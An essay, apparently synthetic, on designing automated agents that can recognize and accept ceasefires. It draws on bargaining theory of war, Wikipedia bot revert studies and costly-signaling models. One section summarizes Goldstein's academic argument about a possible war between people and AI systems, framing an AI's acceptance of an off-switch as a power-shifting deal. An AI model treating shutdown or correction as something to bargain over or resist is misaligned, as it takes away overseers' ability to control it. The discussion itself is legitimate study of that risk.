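# Designing automated agents that can recognize and accept a ceasefire

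## Ceasefires, surrender and automated agents in conflict

A ceasefire is an agreed or reciprocated halt to attacks that leaves the underlying dispute unsettled. Ceasefires are common in war. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) records 2,202 of them in civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020. They range from detailed written agreements to verbal ones, and include halts that one side declared alone.

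An automated agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each step. The person or organization it works for is its principal. When principals want incompatible things, their agents can end up attacking each other, where an attack is any act that damages the other side's position, such as a missile strike or the deletion of another program's work. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" only for failures to cooperate among agents with different goals, and calls the same failure among agents with a shared goal "miscoordination". It also points out that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. Agents in such a conflict can need a ceasefire, since obeying their principals does not by itself give them a way to stop fighting.

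### Ceasefire, surrender and settlement

In a surrender, one side stops fighting and concedes. A settlement is an agreement on the dispute itself, meant to remove the reason to fight. A ceasefire stops attacks by both sides but leaves the dispute unresolved.

Researchers who record how wars end make similar distinctions. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) uses "incompatibility" to mean the stated positions of the two sides that cannot both be satisfied. Under its definitions, a ceasefire agreement ends the use of force and may offer fighters an amnesty, but does not resolve the incompatibility. A peace agreement is more comprehensive, and if one immediately follows a ceasefire, UCDP treats the peace agreement as the main cause of the conflict's end. Its definition of victory includes capitulation by one side.

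Everyday usage is much looser. *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022), written by DPPA, the United Nations department that supports peace talks, says that no single definition is generally accepted. It applies the word to truces, armistices and "definitive" ceasefires, which usually come at the end of a successful political process, as part of a settlement. International humanitarian law defines none of these terms, according to the London policy institute Chatham House. "Ceasefire" has been used both for a four-hour pause in the besieged Philippine town of Marawi in 2017, long enough for civilians to leave, and for the permanent ceasefire in Sudan's 2005 peace agreement.

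The word "ceasefire" alone gives a program very little information, so the program also needs the terms of the agreement. According to UN DPPA, a written agreement normally states its purpose, when it takes effect, the area it covers, the activities it prohibits and permits, and a way to check compliance or at least settle disputes.

A ceasefire is easier to reach than a settlement because it leaves the dispute open. Sides that cannot agree on who should have a territory may still agree to stop shelling it. The open dispute also makes a ceasefire fragile. Bara, Clayton and Rustad (2021) observe in *Understanding Ceasefires* that a return to violence is often likely because the dispute remains unresolved.

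### When stopping is worth something

A ceasefire can benefit both sides only if the contest is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. If a halt would leave one side better off than fighting on, it would leave the other worse off, so the other side would refuse. Both sides would accept a halt only if it made no difference to either.

Chess is zero-sum, so when two players agree to a draw, neither gains if both have judged the position correctly. If both believe they have gained, at least one has misjudged it. A player who accepts a draw because she is tired is weighing something outside the game, and once her tiredness is counted, the contest is no longer zero-sum. An agent trained only on zero-sum games has no incentive to learn to offer or accept a halt.

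In a mixed-motive game the sides' interests conflict only in part, and both can gain by restraint. Most real fights are of this kind, for the dull reason that fighting costs something. A small numerical example makes the point. Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100 units. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6 and B wins it with probability 0.4, and the fight costs each side 10 whoever wins. The expected payoffs from fighting are

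- for A: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50
- for B: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

Together the two sides can expect 80 from fighting over a prize of 100, so fighting wastes 20. Both sides would therefore do better with any division that gives A more than 50 and B more than 30, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. If fighting had no costs, the expected payoffs would be 60 for A and 40 for B, which add up to 100, and neither side could gain from stopping except at the other's expense.

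In the same example, offering B a ceasefire is very different from demanding its surrender. If B surrenders, it avoids the cost of fighting but gets none of the prize, so its payoff is 0. Fighting on is worth 30, so B fights even though it will probably lose. Surrender is better for B only when A's chance of winning is above 0.9, because B's expected share of the prize is then less than the 10 that fighting costs. An agent that treats B's refusal to surrender as a refusal to stop fighting is making a mistake, because B might have welcomed a ceasefire.

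Whether a truce lasts also depends on how easily the sides can share what they are fighting over. Hanson, cited by Bara, Clayton and Rustad, found that long-term truces occurred in more than a third of separatist conflicts since 1989 but were rare where rebels wanted to take over the central government. Hanson's explanation is that separatist fighting is more geographically contained and the stakes are less extreme. Two sides can also divide a territory much more easily than they can divide a presidency.

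### A contest that goes on

The prize contest consists of a single fight, after which one side has the prize. It is useful for asking whether a deal exists, but it leaves out what happens afterward. A ceasefire leaves both sides armed and their dispute unresolved, so an example of one must include what they could do after agreeing to it.

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice period after period, and each can respond to what the other did before. In the version used here, each side either attacks or holds fire in every period. Each cell lists A's payoff for that period first, then B's.

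| | B holds fire | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds fire | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Within a single period, a side scores more by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side holds fire, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. If both sides attack, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 by holding fire. Taking turns attacking is also worse than mutual restraint, because a side that gets 5 in one period and 0 in the next averages only 2.5.

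The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the next period counts relative to this one. A payoff of *x* in every period, starting now, is worth *x* + δ*x* + δ²*x* + … = *x*/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, unbroken restraint is worth 30 to each side and unbroken fighting is worth 10. For an agent with δ close to 0, the 5 it gets today from a surprise attack outweighs nearly everything that could follow. The discount factor can also represent the probability that the game continues for another period, so a ceasefire between agents that will probably never meet again is weak.

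In machine learning, an agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Its reward is the number its designers built or trained it to maximize, which in these two examples is the payoff.

The best-known policy for a repeated game like this is tit-for-tat, in which an agent holds fire in the first period and then copies the other side's last move. Two agents that follow it never attack each other, and each earns 3 per period. Against an agent that always attacks, tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first period and 1 in each later period, so it loses badly only once. It handles mistakes less well, because one accidental attack sets off a chain of retaliation.

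### The Wikipedia bots

Tit-for-tat requires an agent to know whether the other side has attacked. This is obvious in the table, but a well-documented case from Wikipedia shows that it can be much harder to tell elsewhere.

Wikipedia's bots are programs that edit the encyclopedia from their own approved accounts, doing repetitive work such as correcting spelling and maintaining links. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) studied them in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. It measured disagreement by counting reverts, which are edits that undo someone else's contribution by restoring an earlier version of the article. On the English edition, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the decade, while a human reverted other humans 3 times. The bots' average was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. Bots also returned each other's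 reverts more often than humans did, but more slowly, typically after about a month, so some of these "fights" lasted years.

Tsvetkova and colleagues were more careful than the press coverage that followed. They noted that bots edit far more than people do, and that reverts make up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'. They found that most of the disagreement was among bots that maintained links between language editions, and suspected that it arose because the bots' owners did not formally coordinate.

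Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, rebuilt the data for seven language editions up to the end of 2016 and examined what the bots had been doing. Bots reverted other bots 561,936 times in articles, and 93.9% of those reverts drew no revert in reply. Half of the reverts undid an edit more than 62 days old.

Much of what had looked like fighting between bots was maintenance. In March 2013 a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots to the English Wikipedia. Measured by reverts, this would count as a major conflict, but Addbot's operator had received permission to remove links that a new central database, Wikidata, had made redundant.

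Another supposed feud, between Xqbot and DarknessBot, began when human editors disagreed about whether to put spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States. One editor added the spaces, and Xqbot pointed an old title at the new one so that readers would not pass through two redirects. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot pointed the old title back. This restored the exact text that Xqbot had replaced, so the edit registers as a revert, even though both bots were running the same code for the same purpose.

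To find out how common real conflict was, Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts using more than 60 patterns in the bots' edit summaries and checked random samples by hand. Their cautious upper limit for genuine conflict was 4% of bot-on-bot reverts in articles. For a closer estimate, they excluded known routine work, isolated reverts and those made more than 180 days after the original edit. This left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5%.

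These figures rely on summaries that developers programmed the bots to report, which may differ from what the bots did. The data also include years after 2010, when the mass removal of old links increased the number of harmless reverts, so the share of real conflict in the first decade may have been higher. Still, the link maintenance that Tsvetkova and colleagues identified as the main source of disagreement turned out to be routine work, and the replication is the better guide to what the bots were doing.

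If the 0.5% estimate is right, an agent that treats every revert as an attack and reverts back would be wrong about 199 times in 200. Each mistake would undo useful work and could start a real fight.

Real conflicts between bots did happen, though. Mathbot kept lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a long form, and FrescoBot shortened links of that form wherever it found them. They undid each other's work 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. Each bot was following its own rule about links rather than retaliating, and neither task, as Geiger and Halfaker describe them, referred to the other bot. Neither bot's policy had an input that could receive an offer to stop.

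In July 2016 a faster exchange began between AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, and CyberBot II, which was supposed to add archived copies of dead links but, because of a bug, deleted parts of references instead. They reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. CyberBot II's edit summaries still described its edits as rescuing sources, so an agent that relied on the other side's account of its actions would have misread the case. The developers agreed on what the bots should do, so the exchange was closer to what Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination than to conflict.

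People ended these fights. CyberBot II's developer switched it off, found the bug and turned it back on. A separate dispute, over whether Mathbot's lists should link to redirects and disambiguation pages, took two months and 17,500 words of argument to settle. The bots had no part in negotiating the settlement, under which Mathbot followed the general guidelines in the main lists and kept separate lists elsewhere.

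### Five tasks

An agent that could stop a fight without waiting for its developer would have five things to do: recognize, accept, commit, halt and keep.

To accept a ceasefire, an automated agent must recognize that it is in a conflict, and then that a message or a lull is a real offer to stop fighting. Some offers are insincere. UN DPPA warns that parties may exploit a preliminary ceasefire to strengthen their positions on the ground, and Chatham House notes that a pause gives forces time to reposition and resupply.

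If the offer looks real, the agent has to decide whether to accept it by comparing its terms with what its principal could expect from fighting on. In the prize contest, B should turn down a permanent division that gives it 20, even if the offer is sincere, because fighting is worth 30.

Accepting a ceasefire is of little use unless the agent can also commit, that is, make its own promise believable. This is difficult in the repeated game because an attacker gains 5 by striking a side that has just stopped, and both sides know this from the payoff table.

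After accepting a ceasefire, the agent must halt every attack, including any it has already launched or handed over to other programs. Armies need time to do this. According to Chatham House, a suspension of hostilities often begins some days after the parties adopt it, which gives them time to instruct their forces.

Finally, the agent must keep the ceasefire when something goes wrong, as usually happens. A serious violation by one side can lead the other to terminate the agreement, but Bara, Clayton and Rustad stress that ceasefires can also survive violence, depending on how the parties manage it. About 70% of the ceasefires in the civil-conflict data have no provisions for monitoring or verification, so the parties often have to work out for themselves whether a shot was an accident and how forcefully to respond.

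## Why adversaries keep fighting when both would gain by stopping

In the prize contest, fighting destroys 20 of the 100 units at stake, so two sides that fight have passed up deals that both would have preferred. Real wars pose the same puzzle. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that an explanation of war has to identify what stopped the two sides from agreeing on the likely result and keeping what the war destroyed. Showing that both sides thought the war was worth fighting is not enough, because they would still have done better with such an agreement. The title of Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025) refers to this change to seeing war as a failure of bargaining.

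### The bargaining range

In the prize contest, the bargaining range for A's share runs from 50, the least A will accept, to 70, the most B will concede.

In general, if A wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, the total cost of fighting. The chance of victory affects only where the range lies. If A's chance rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the range would move to between 70 and 90 but still be 20 wide, so A could get a better settlement without fighting.

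Fearon's proof that there is a range of settlements both sides prefer to fighting rests on three assumptions. Both sides know that there is one true probability of victory, even if they do not know what it is. Neither side prefers a coin toss for the whole prize to a guaranteed half of it, and the prize can be divided.

Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because the sides can usually add money, bring in other issues or take turns. He noted that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) develops the lottery idea. If only one side can have the prize, fighting is already a lottery. Suppose the prize is worth 100, A wins 60% of the time, and each side loses 10 by fighting. Fighting is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B on average, while a random draw with the same odds would be worth 60 and 40. But the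 loser of the draw may refuse to hand over the prize. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as a commitment problem, meaning that a deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. The other main explanation for fighting is that each side knows something the other does not.

### Private information and the reasons to lie

Suppose B believes its chance of winning is 0.7 when it is actually 0.4. B then expects 60 from fighting while A still expects 50, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. In this example, the range of divisions both sides would accept disappears once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.2, because the costs of fighting offset only 0.2 of excess optimism.

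Fearon did not think disagreement was a sufficient explanation. Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, he held that fully rational sides with the same information would reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ, each must have private information, and both could avoid a damaging fight by sharing it. They don't because each also wants a good deal, and lying may get it a better one.

This can lead to war even if both sides agree on who would probably win. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing whether fighting would cost B 10 or 30. If it would cost 10, B will let A have up to 70. If it would cost 30, fighting is worth only 10 to B, so B will let A have up to 90. B will therefore accept a demand for 70 in either case, while a demand for 90 gets A either 90 or a fight worth 50 to A. If A thinks B's costs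 are more likely to be high than low, demanding 90 has the higher expected value, and a rational A would do so knowing that it risks war.

A has no reason to believe B when B says its costs of fighting are low, because B would like A to believe this whether or not it is true. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk, because B loses nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. Fearon showed that letting B make such an announcement changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, so long as A does not choose its demand at random. To be informative, a signal has to carry a loss or risk that a less determined side would avoid. Mobilizing troops can be such a signal, but it also makes war more likely.

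The July crisis of 1914 is one of Fearon's examples. On July 21, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

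Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia and Japan disagreed about their relative military strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. If Russia had known this too, it might have made concessions. But Russia would not have believed Japan without evidence, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have spoiled the plan.

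Better negotiating procedures can reduce the danger but may not eliminate it. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, found that, under weak conditions, no bargaining procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace, whatever the order of offers and replies. Uncertainty about the other side's strength was a much greater obstacle than uncertainty about its costs. This makes sense in the prize contest, where B's costs affect only B's payoff from fighting, while B's strength also affects A's.

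### Learning by fighting

If private information keeps a war going, the war should end when the sides have learned enough. Slantchev (2003) modeled how they learn in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*. Two sides take turns making offers and fight a battle whenever one rejects an offer. Winning battles brings a side closer to total victory. One side, A, does not know whether its opponent, B, is weak, moderately strong or very strong.

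Battles give A some evidence that B cannot fake. Suppose, to simplify, that A would win 80% of battles against a weak opponent and 40% against a strong one, and that A initially thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong. One victory raises the probability that B is weak to 67%, and three in a row raise it to 89%. Luck affects every battle, so this evidence alone never makes A certain.

In Slantchev's model, A learns more about B's strength from B's offers and replies than from battles, even though B can manipulate its offers and replies more easily. Rejecting a reasonable offer means fighting another battle, which a weak side is less able to withstand. When both sides are patient enough, A begins with an offer that only a weak B would accept. If a battle follows, a moderately strong B then makes an offer that A accepts, while a very strong B deliberately makes one that A will reject.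 After a second battle, A offers terms that any B would accept.

Under Slantchev's "principle of convergence," fighting stops providing useful information once both sides agree on how likely each outcome is. They do not have to agree on who will win, so a side can settle while it still has a good chance of victory, as A would in the prize contest if B offered it 60.

The rapid settlement depends heavily on the rules of the model. Each side must make a counteroffer on its turn, and Slantchev acknowledged that this speeds up the flow of information. In *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?*, Langlois and Langlois (2012) let the sides make offers whenever they liked. The gradual concessions disappeared, and each side held to an extreme position until much of the war had been fought, hoping that the other would give in. According to a note in the paper, a side that must wait its turn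 is hurt by the delay if it rejects an offer, so it has a reason to accept now. Without turns, that reason is gone. Software agents can usually send a message at any time, so the version without turns describes them better.

Convergence can also fail because of what the sides are uncertain about. *Slow to Learn*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, considers a side that does not know how much its opponent wants to conquer. In that case, bargaining while fighting does not fully separate opponents with large ambitions from those with small ones.

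### The ratchet effect

Slantchev's model assumes that a deal holds once a side accepts it. Fearon (2007) dropped this assumption in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* and found that accepting an offer could be dangerous.

In one model, a government fights a rebel group that may be strong or weak. The government can never destroy a strong group, while a weak one survives each period of fighting with probability β. In each period, the government offers the rebels a share of the state's revenue for that period only. It wants to make a low offer that only a weak group would accept. But accepting reveals that the group is weak, so the government will offer it less next time. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

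The government could try to compensate the weak group in advance. Suppose either kind of group gets *r* from a period of fighting, and β and the discount factor δ are both 0.9. By Fearon's formula, a weak group would need about 4.4*r* in the first period to make up for the worse terms that would follow. A strong group would also take 4.4*r* and then go back to war. Whenever δ exceeds 1/(1 + β), about 0.53 here, no offer attracts only the weak group.

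The government can therefore only find out how strong the rebels are by fighting. If it is confident enough that they are weak, it makes offers that it knows they will refuse and tries to destroy them. The longer they survive, the more likely it becomes that they are strong, and eventually the government offers terms that either a weak or a strong group would accept. Suppose a weak group would last ten months on average, and the government starts out 90% sure that the group is weak but will make a serious offer only once it is no more than 50% sure. When offers can follow each other almost instantly, Fearon's formula gives up to 22 months of fighting before a serious offer.

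More frequent offers would shrink the fighting toward zero if the government could bind itself to any offer the rebels accepted. Without that commitment, they only let the government withdraw good terms sooner. Two programs that exchange a thousand proposals a second could keep fighting for the same reason.

The result depends on how badly a weak group does once it has revealed that it is weak. Fearon's main analysis gives the government all the bargaining power at that point. If the group could still hold out for good terms, the government might again be able to make an offer that only weak groups accept. For an agent deciding whether to accept a ceasefire, it therefore matters how soon the other side could reopen the terms, as well as how good they are now.

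### When a pause changes who would win

A deal can also fail when neither side has any secrets. Suppose A and B are fighting over something worth 100, and each loses 10 by fighting. Both know that a pause would let B rebuild, raising its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7. After the pause, B could expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from fighting, so it would reject any deal that left A with more than 40. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting now, so it rejects the pause and attacks, although both know that fighting wastes a total of 20.

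Both sides would prefer many possible divisions to fighting now. If B could promise A a permanent share of 55, for example, A would gain 5 and B would gain 15. But once B is stronger, it will want at least 60 for itself, and A knows this. Even a sincere promise from B would not solve the problem, because B will later be able to break it.

If B's chance rises by Δ, the most A can keep after the pause is 70 − 100Δ. This is less than 50 whenever Δ is greater than 0.2, because the shift in power is then worth more than 20, the total cost of fighting. A smaller shift would make the pause less attractive to A but wouldn't rule it out.

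Powell proved a general version of this result. Let *M*<sub>A</sub> and *M*<sub>B</sub> be what the sides can secure by fighting now, *M*′<sub>B</sub> what B can secure by fighting in the next period, and *V* the value of everything there is to divide. Bargaining breaks down when

δ*M*′<sub>B</sub> − *M*<sub>B</sub> > *V* − (*M*<sub>A</sub> + *M*<sub>B</sub>).

The left side is the growth in B's power, and the right side is what A and B together save by not fighting. With δ close to 1, the example gives 60 − 30 = 30 on the left and 100 − 80 = 20 on the right, so A fights. B can try to prevent this by offering concessions, but it can hand over only what exists today, and A will not believe promises to hand over more later.

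In much of Powell's analysis, fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the prize no matter who wins. For very patient sides, the condition then becomes Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, the shift has to exceed 0.25, a little more than in the simpler calculation because less is left for the winner. B's gain of 0.3 is still enough to cause a fight.

A first-strike advantage works similarly. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first, but only 0.45 if B did. A could expect 65 from a surprise attack and B could expect 45. These add up to 110, so no division of the prize would keep both from attacking. A side that negotiates gives the other a chance to strike first, which Powell also counts as a shift in power.

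Fearon compared adversaries who would each gain by striking first to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Repeated play does not help them, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. For the same reason, tit-for-tat does little for a side that a surprise attack could destroy completely. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages had rarely caused wars on their own. He suggested that they more often narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

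Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. The Golan Heights, fought over in the 1967 Six Day War, would give whoever held them an advantage in any later fight. Giving up such ground invites further demands. But according to earlier work by Fearon that Powell discusses, if each concession changes the military balance only slightly, the weaker side can keep conceding and never find it worthwhile to fight. Peace breaks down when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, greatly increases the other side's chances of winning. A ceasefire that transfers control in small steps can therefore be safer than one that hands over something decisive all at once.

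Powell turned to commitment problems partly because private information explains long wars poorly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and after a few years the fighters usually know a lot about each other. Learning can also lead to war. Britain made concessions to Germany in the 1930s while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as his aims became clearer.

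Both sides must also pay to stay prepared for a ceasefire to fail, an expense that a full settlement might avoid. Powell showed that a side may prefer war if guarding the peace is expensive enough. If A receives 60 under a truce but must spend 15 to protect it, A keeps 45, which is less than it expects from fighting. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship.

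### How destruction can make peace possible

If a commitment problem started a war, it is unclear why the war should end before one side has been destroyed, yet most wars do. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2006) counts 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67, or 64%, ended short of total military victory. The paper proposes that the fighting itself gradually removes the temptation to attack.

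In one numerical example, two equal sides each have 30 units of resources and dispute a prize worth 12, for a total of 72. Every battle costs each side 1 unit and carries an 18% chance that one of them collapses, leaving everything to the other. If both fight, they share the risk equally. If one attacks while the other holds its fire, the side under attack bears the whole risk. The sides may agree to divide all their resources before any battle, but either can then break the agreement with a surprise attack.

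At first there is so much to win that no agreement is safe. As the fighting destroys resources, a successful surprise attack becomes less valuable. If neither side has collapsed after 12 battles, they have destroyed 24 units fighting over a prize worth 12, and with 48 units left they make a peace that neither wants to break. An equal split gives each side 24. Either could have kept its original 30 by conceding the prize at the start, so both end up worse off, although neither made a mistake.

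The prospect of a later peace helps prolong the war. If each side could convince the other that it would answer a surprise attack by fighting to the end, peace would be possible from period 6. But both know that they will want to settle in period 13, so neither believes the threat. If they miss that opportunity, the next comes in period 20, when only 34 units are left.

The example shows that destruction can solve a commitment problem, but it is weak evidence that wars usually end this way. With an 18% chance of collapse in each battle, there is only about a 9% chance that both sides survive 12 battles. Otherwise the war ends in total victory for one side, whereas most historical wars did not. These odds depend on the numbers chosen. Fearon also objected that an earlier version of the model relies on strong assumptions about how fighting works and leaves out wars that ended because the sides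 had learned something. In any case, a designer would want an agent to reach a stable peace before most of what it was protecting had been destroyed.

### Goldstein on AI systems and people

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to a possible war between people and AI systems that have broadly human-level power, plan strategically, and have goals in conflict with ours. He argues that both kinds of bargaining failure would be especially likely.

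His main point about information is that people would find it hard to judge the strength of an AI opponent. A score on a multiple-choice test cannot be converted into a probability of winning a war, and there are no past wars of this kind to learn from. AI systems may also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions, and might fight over access to information instead of territory.

Goldstein recognizes that two sides can agree on the odds even when the outcome is hard to predict. He responds that people and AI systems may analyze the same evidence differently, and that people may be overconfident. Some may assume that AI will always be docile, which amounts to putting their own chance of victory at 1. In the prize contest, a side that believed this would expect 90 from fighting and would offer its opponent at most 10.

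On commitment, he argues that AI systems can become more capable very quickly. More data and computing power improve them, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may also improve themselves. People who expected to be much weaker later would have a reason to fight early, just as A does when B is about to rebuild.

Some agreements that people and AI might want to make would shift power between them. An AI system that accepted an off-switch would be weaker afterward and would have to rely on people to keep their side of the deal. An agreement that let AI systems improve themselves would make them stronger. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise here, since even limited self-improvement would shift power somewhat. But a limited shift does not have to cause a war. In the prize contest, A can tolerate an increase of up to 20 percentage points in B's chance of winning, provided that B stops there. Goldstein's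 own proposal to cap increases in AI capabilities fits this reasoning.

Goldstein adds that enemies often limit a war by stopping at a line both sides recognize without discussion, such as a coast. AI systems without cities or territory might not share these natural stopping places with people. He gives reasons to expect trouble but doesn't estimate how likely it is. His argument is strongest for opponents as different as people and machines, and two software agents may have much more in common.

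### What carries over to software agents

The theory assumes that both sides are bargaining, but Wikipedia's Mathbot and FrescoBot were not. Private information and commitment problems therefore don't explain why the two bots kept undoing each other's work. Those causes matter only for agents that can recognize a dispute and negotiate over it.

The assumption that fighting is costly may not hold for automated agents, because a program can often repeat an attack for almost nothing. If fighting in the prize contest cost each side 1 instead of 10, the bargaining range would shrink from 50–70 to 59–61. Peace would save only 2 units in total, so slight overconfidence or a small shift in power would be enough to prevent a deal. The range can also disappear from an agent's calculations if its reward counts what it wins but omits the costs to its principal. Stopping would then not increase the agent's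 reward, even if it left the principal much better off.

The claim that the same information leads to the same beliefs should hold fairly well for two copies of one model, but less well for models trained differently. Those models might keep disagreeing about who would win even after sharing everything they knew. Fearon would classify this disagreement as a limit on rationality, but it would still close the bargaining range.

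An opponent can sometimes inspect or test a copy of a program, which it can't do with an army. This could make claims about the program's strength believable, but the motive for secrecy remains because the opponent could also look for weaknesses. Japan faced the same choice between proving its strength and protecting its secrets in 1904, before its war with Russia.

Indivisible prizes should cause little difficulty. Two programs can split computing time or money, and if only one can control a file, they can draw lots for it. But Powell's objection still applies, because the program that loses the draw needs a reason to accept the result.

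Power shifts may be the most serious problem. An army usually needs months to rebuild, but a principal can install a better model during a one-hour pause. The change can happen all at once, so the agents cannot count on the gradual concessions that might otherwise keep the peace. An agent may not know that its principal is planning an upgrade, in which case even a sincere promise from it is weak evidence of what will happen. When fighting reduces each side's payoff by only 1, an upgrade that raised B's chance of winning from 0.40 to 0.43 would give A a reason to attack first.

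Upgrades that help both sides equally leave the bargaining range unchanged, because the range depends on relative strength. Attacking first also makes sense only if it secures something that the opponent's later upgrade cannot take away. In Powell's model, fighting settles the division permanently, but it may settle very little between programs that can restore themselves and their work from backups. An agent that attacks today to avoid a stronger opponent tomorrow may therefore have to face that opponent anyway.

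## Recognizing a sincere offer to stop

An offer to stop can reach an agent as a message or as a change in the other side's behavior, such as a pause in its attacks or a withdrawal from disputed ground. But a side that only wants time to rearm can propose a ceasefire in the same words as a side that wants peace. A lull may mean that an opponent wants to stop, but the opponent may also have crashed or be moving its forces into position. If an agent trusts lulls, it will sometimes hold its fire while the other side reloads, but it needs to consider them to notice an opponent that stops shooting without announcing it.

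Since neither kind of offer proves anything, the agent has to ask how much more likely it makes a wish to stop.

### How much a message should count

Suppose A thinks there is a 0.3 probability that B is sincere, meaning that B would keep the ceasefire it proposes. B then sends a message offering to stop. Sincere opponents send such a message 90% of the time and insincere ones 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 opponents like B, 270 of the 300 sincere ones and 420 of the 700 insincere ones would send it. Since 270 of these 690 messages would come from sincere opponents, A should raise its estimate from 0.3 to about 0.39.

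Now suppose B does something that 90% of sincere opponents would do but only 10% of insincere ones. The number of insincere senders falls from 420 to 70, and the probability that B is sincere rises to 0.79. Sincere opponents are as likely to send this signal as the message, but it is stronger evidence because insincere opponents rarely send it. Whether 0.79 is high enough for A to accept depends on what A would lose by being wrong.

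The absence of a signal is also evidence. If B could have sent the signal that requires a sacrifice but did not, the probability that it is sincere drops to about 0.05. A should be careful with this inference, because a sincere opponent may lack the means to send the signal or may not know that A is looking for it.

A program that applies this arithmetic mechanically can give repeated messages too much weight. If A treated ten copies of the easily sent message as independent evidence, its estimate would rise to 0.96. But an opponent willing to send an insincere offer once is willing to send it ten times, so the copies add almost no evidence.

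### What makes a signal costly

Fearon returned to signals in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), where he distinguished sinking costs from tying hands. A leader sinks costs by doing something that is costly at the start, whatever happens later, such as mobilizing troops. She ties her hands when she will suffer only if she fails to do what she said, as when she makes a public commitment that voters would punish her for breaking. Fearon was writing about threats, but the distinction also applies to offers.

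The earlier repeated game shows how a sunk cost can separate sincere opponents from insincere ones. Suppose a sincere B is patient, with a discount factor of 0.9. Endless fighting is worth 10 to it and endless restraint 30, so it gains 20 if A believes its offer. An insincere B cares little about the future, with a discount factor of 0.2, and plans to attack as soon as A holds fire. It would get 5 instead of 1 in that period, and then the fighting would resume, so it gains only 4 if A believes its offer.

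If B has to destroy equipment worth 5 before A will believe it, a sincere B still comes out 15 ahead, while an insincere B loses 1. Destroying equipment worth any amount between 4 and 20 would have the same effect. If B instead deposits 5 with a third party and forfeits it by attacking, an insincere B that attacks still loses 1, but a sincere B loses nothing. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but with a greater risk of war. In a ceasefire, the corresponding risk is that a sincere side attacks by accident and forfeits its deposit.

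This works only as long as B would gain less from deception than from peace. If A were so exposed during a halt that a surprise attack would be worth 25 to B, an insincere B would be willing to give up more than a sincere one, and no unrecoverable sacrifice by B would let A tell the two apart.

The sacrifice must also be real. An army that blows up a bridge loses it, but a program that deletes a thousand copies of its attack code loses nothing if it has kept a backup. Giving up access that only the opponent or a third party can restore is more convincing.

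### Reassuring a frightened opponent

Uncertainty about sincerity can cause fighting even when almost everyone would prefer peace. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, describe a "Hobbesian trap" that can arise when attacking first brings an advantage. Each side knows how much it would lose by attacking but not how much the other would, and there is a small chance that the other side would attack no matter what. Peaceful sides with the least to lose attack out of fear of such an aggressor. This makes an attack more likely, so peaceful sides with a little more to lose also attack, and so on until, under some assumptions, everyone attacks. According to Baliga and Sjöström, costly signals or even cheap talk may help, but in general only a binding treaty removes the trap.

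The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled how a state can use costly signals to reassure another that mistrusts it. In his model, a trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side, and an untrustworthy one prefers exploitation. The states first face a choice with little at stake, then one with more. Cooperating in the first round can build trust if the step is neither too small nor too large. An untrustworthy state will take a tiny step to set up a bigger betrayal, while a trustworthy state may refuse to take a very large one because the other side could be an aggressor.

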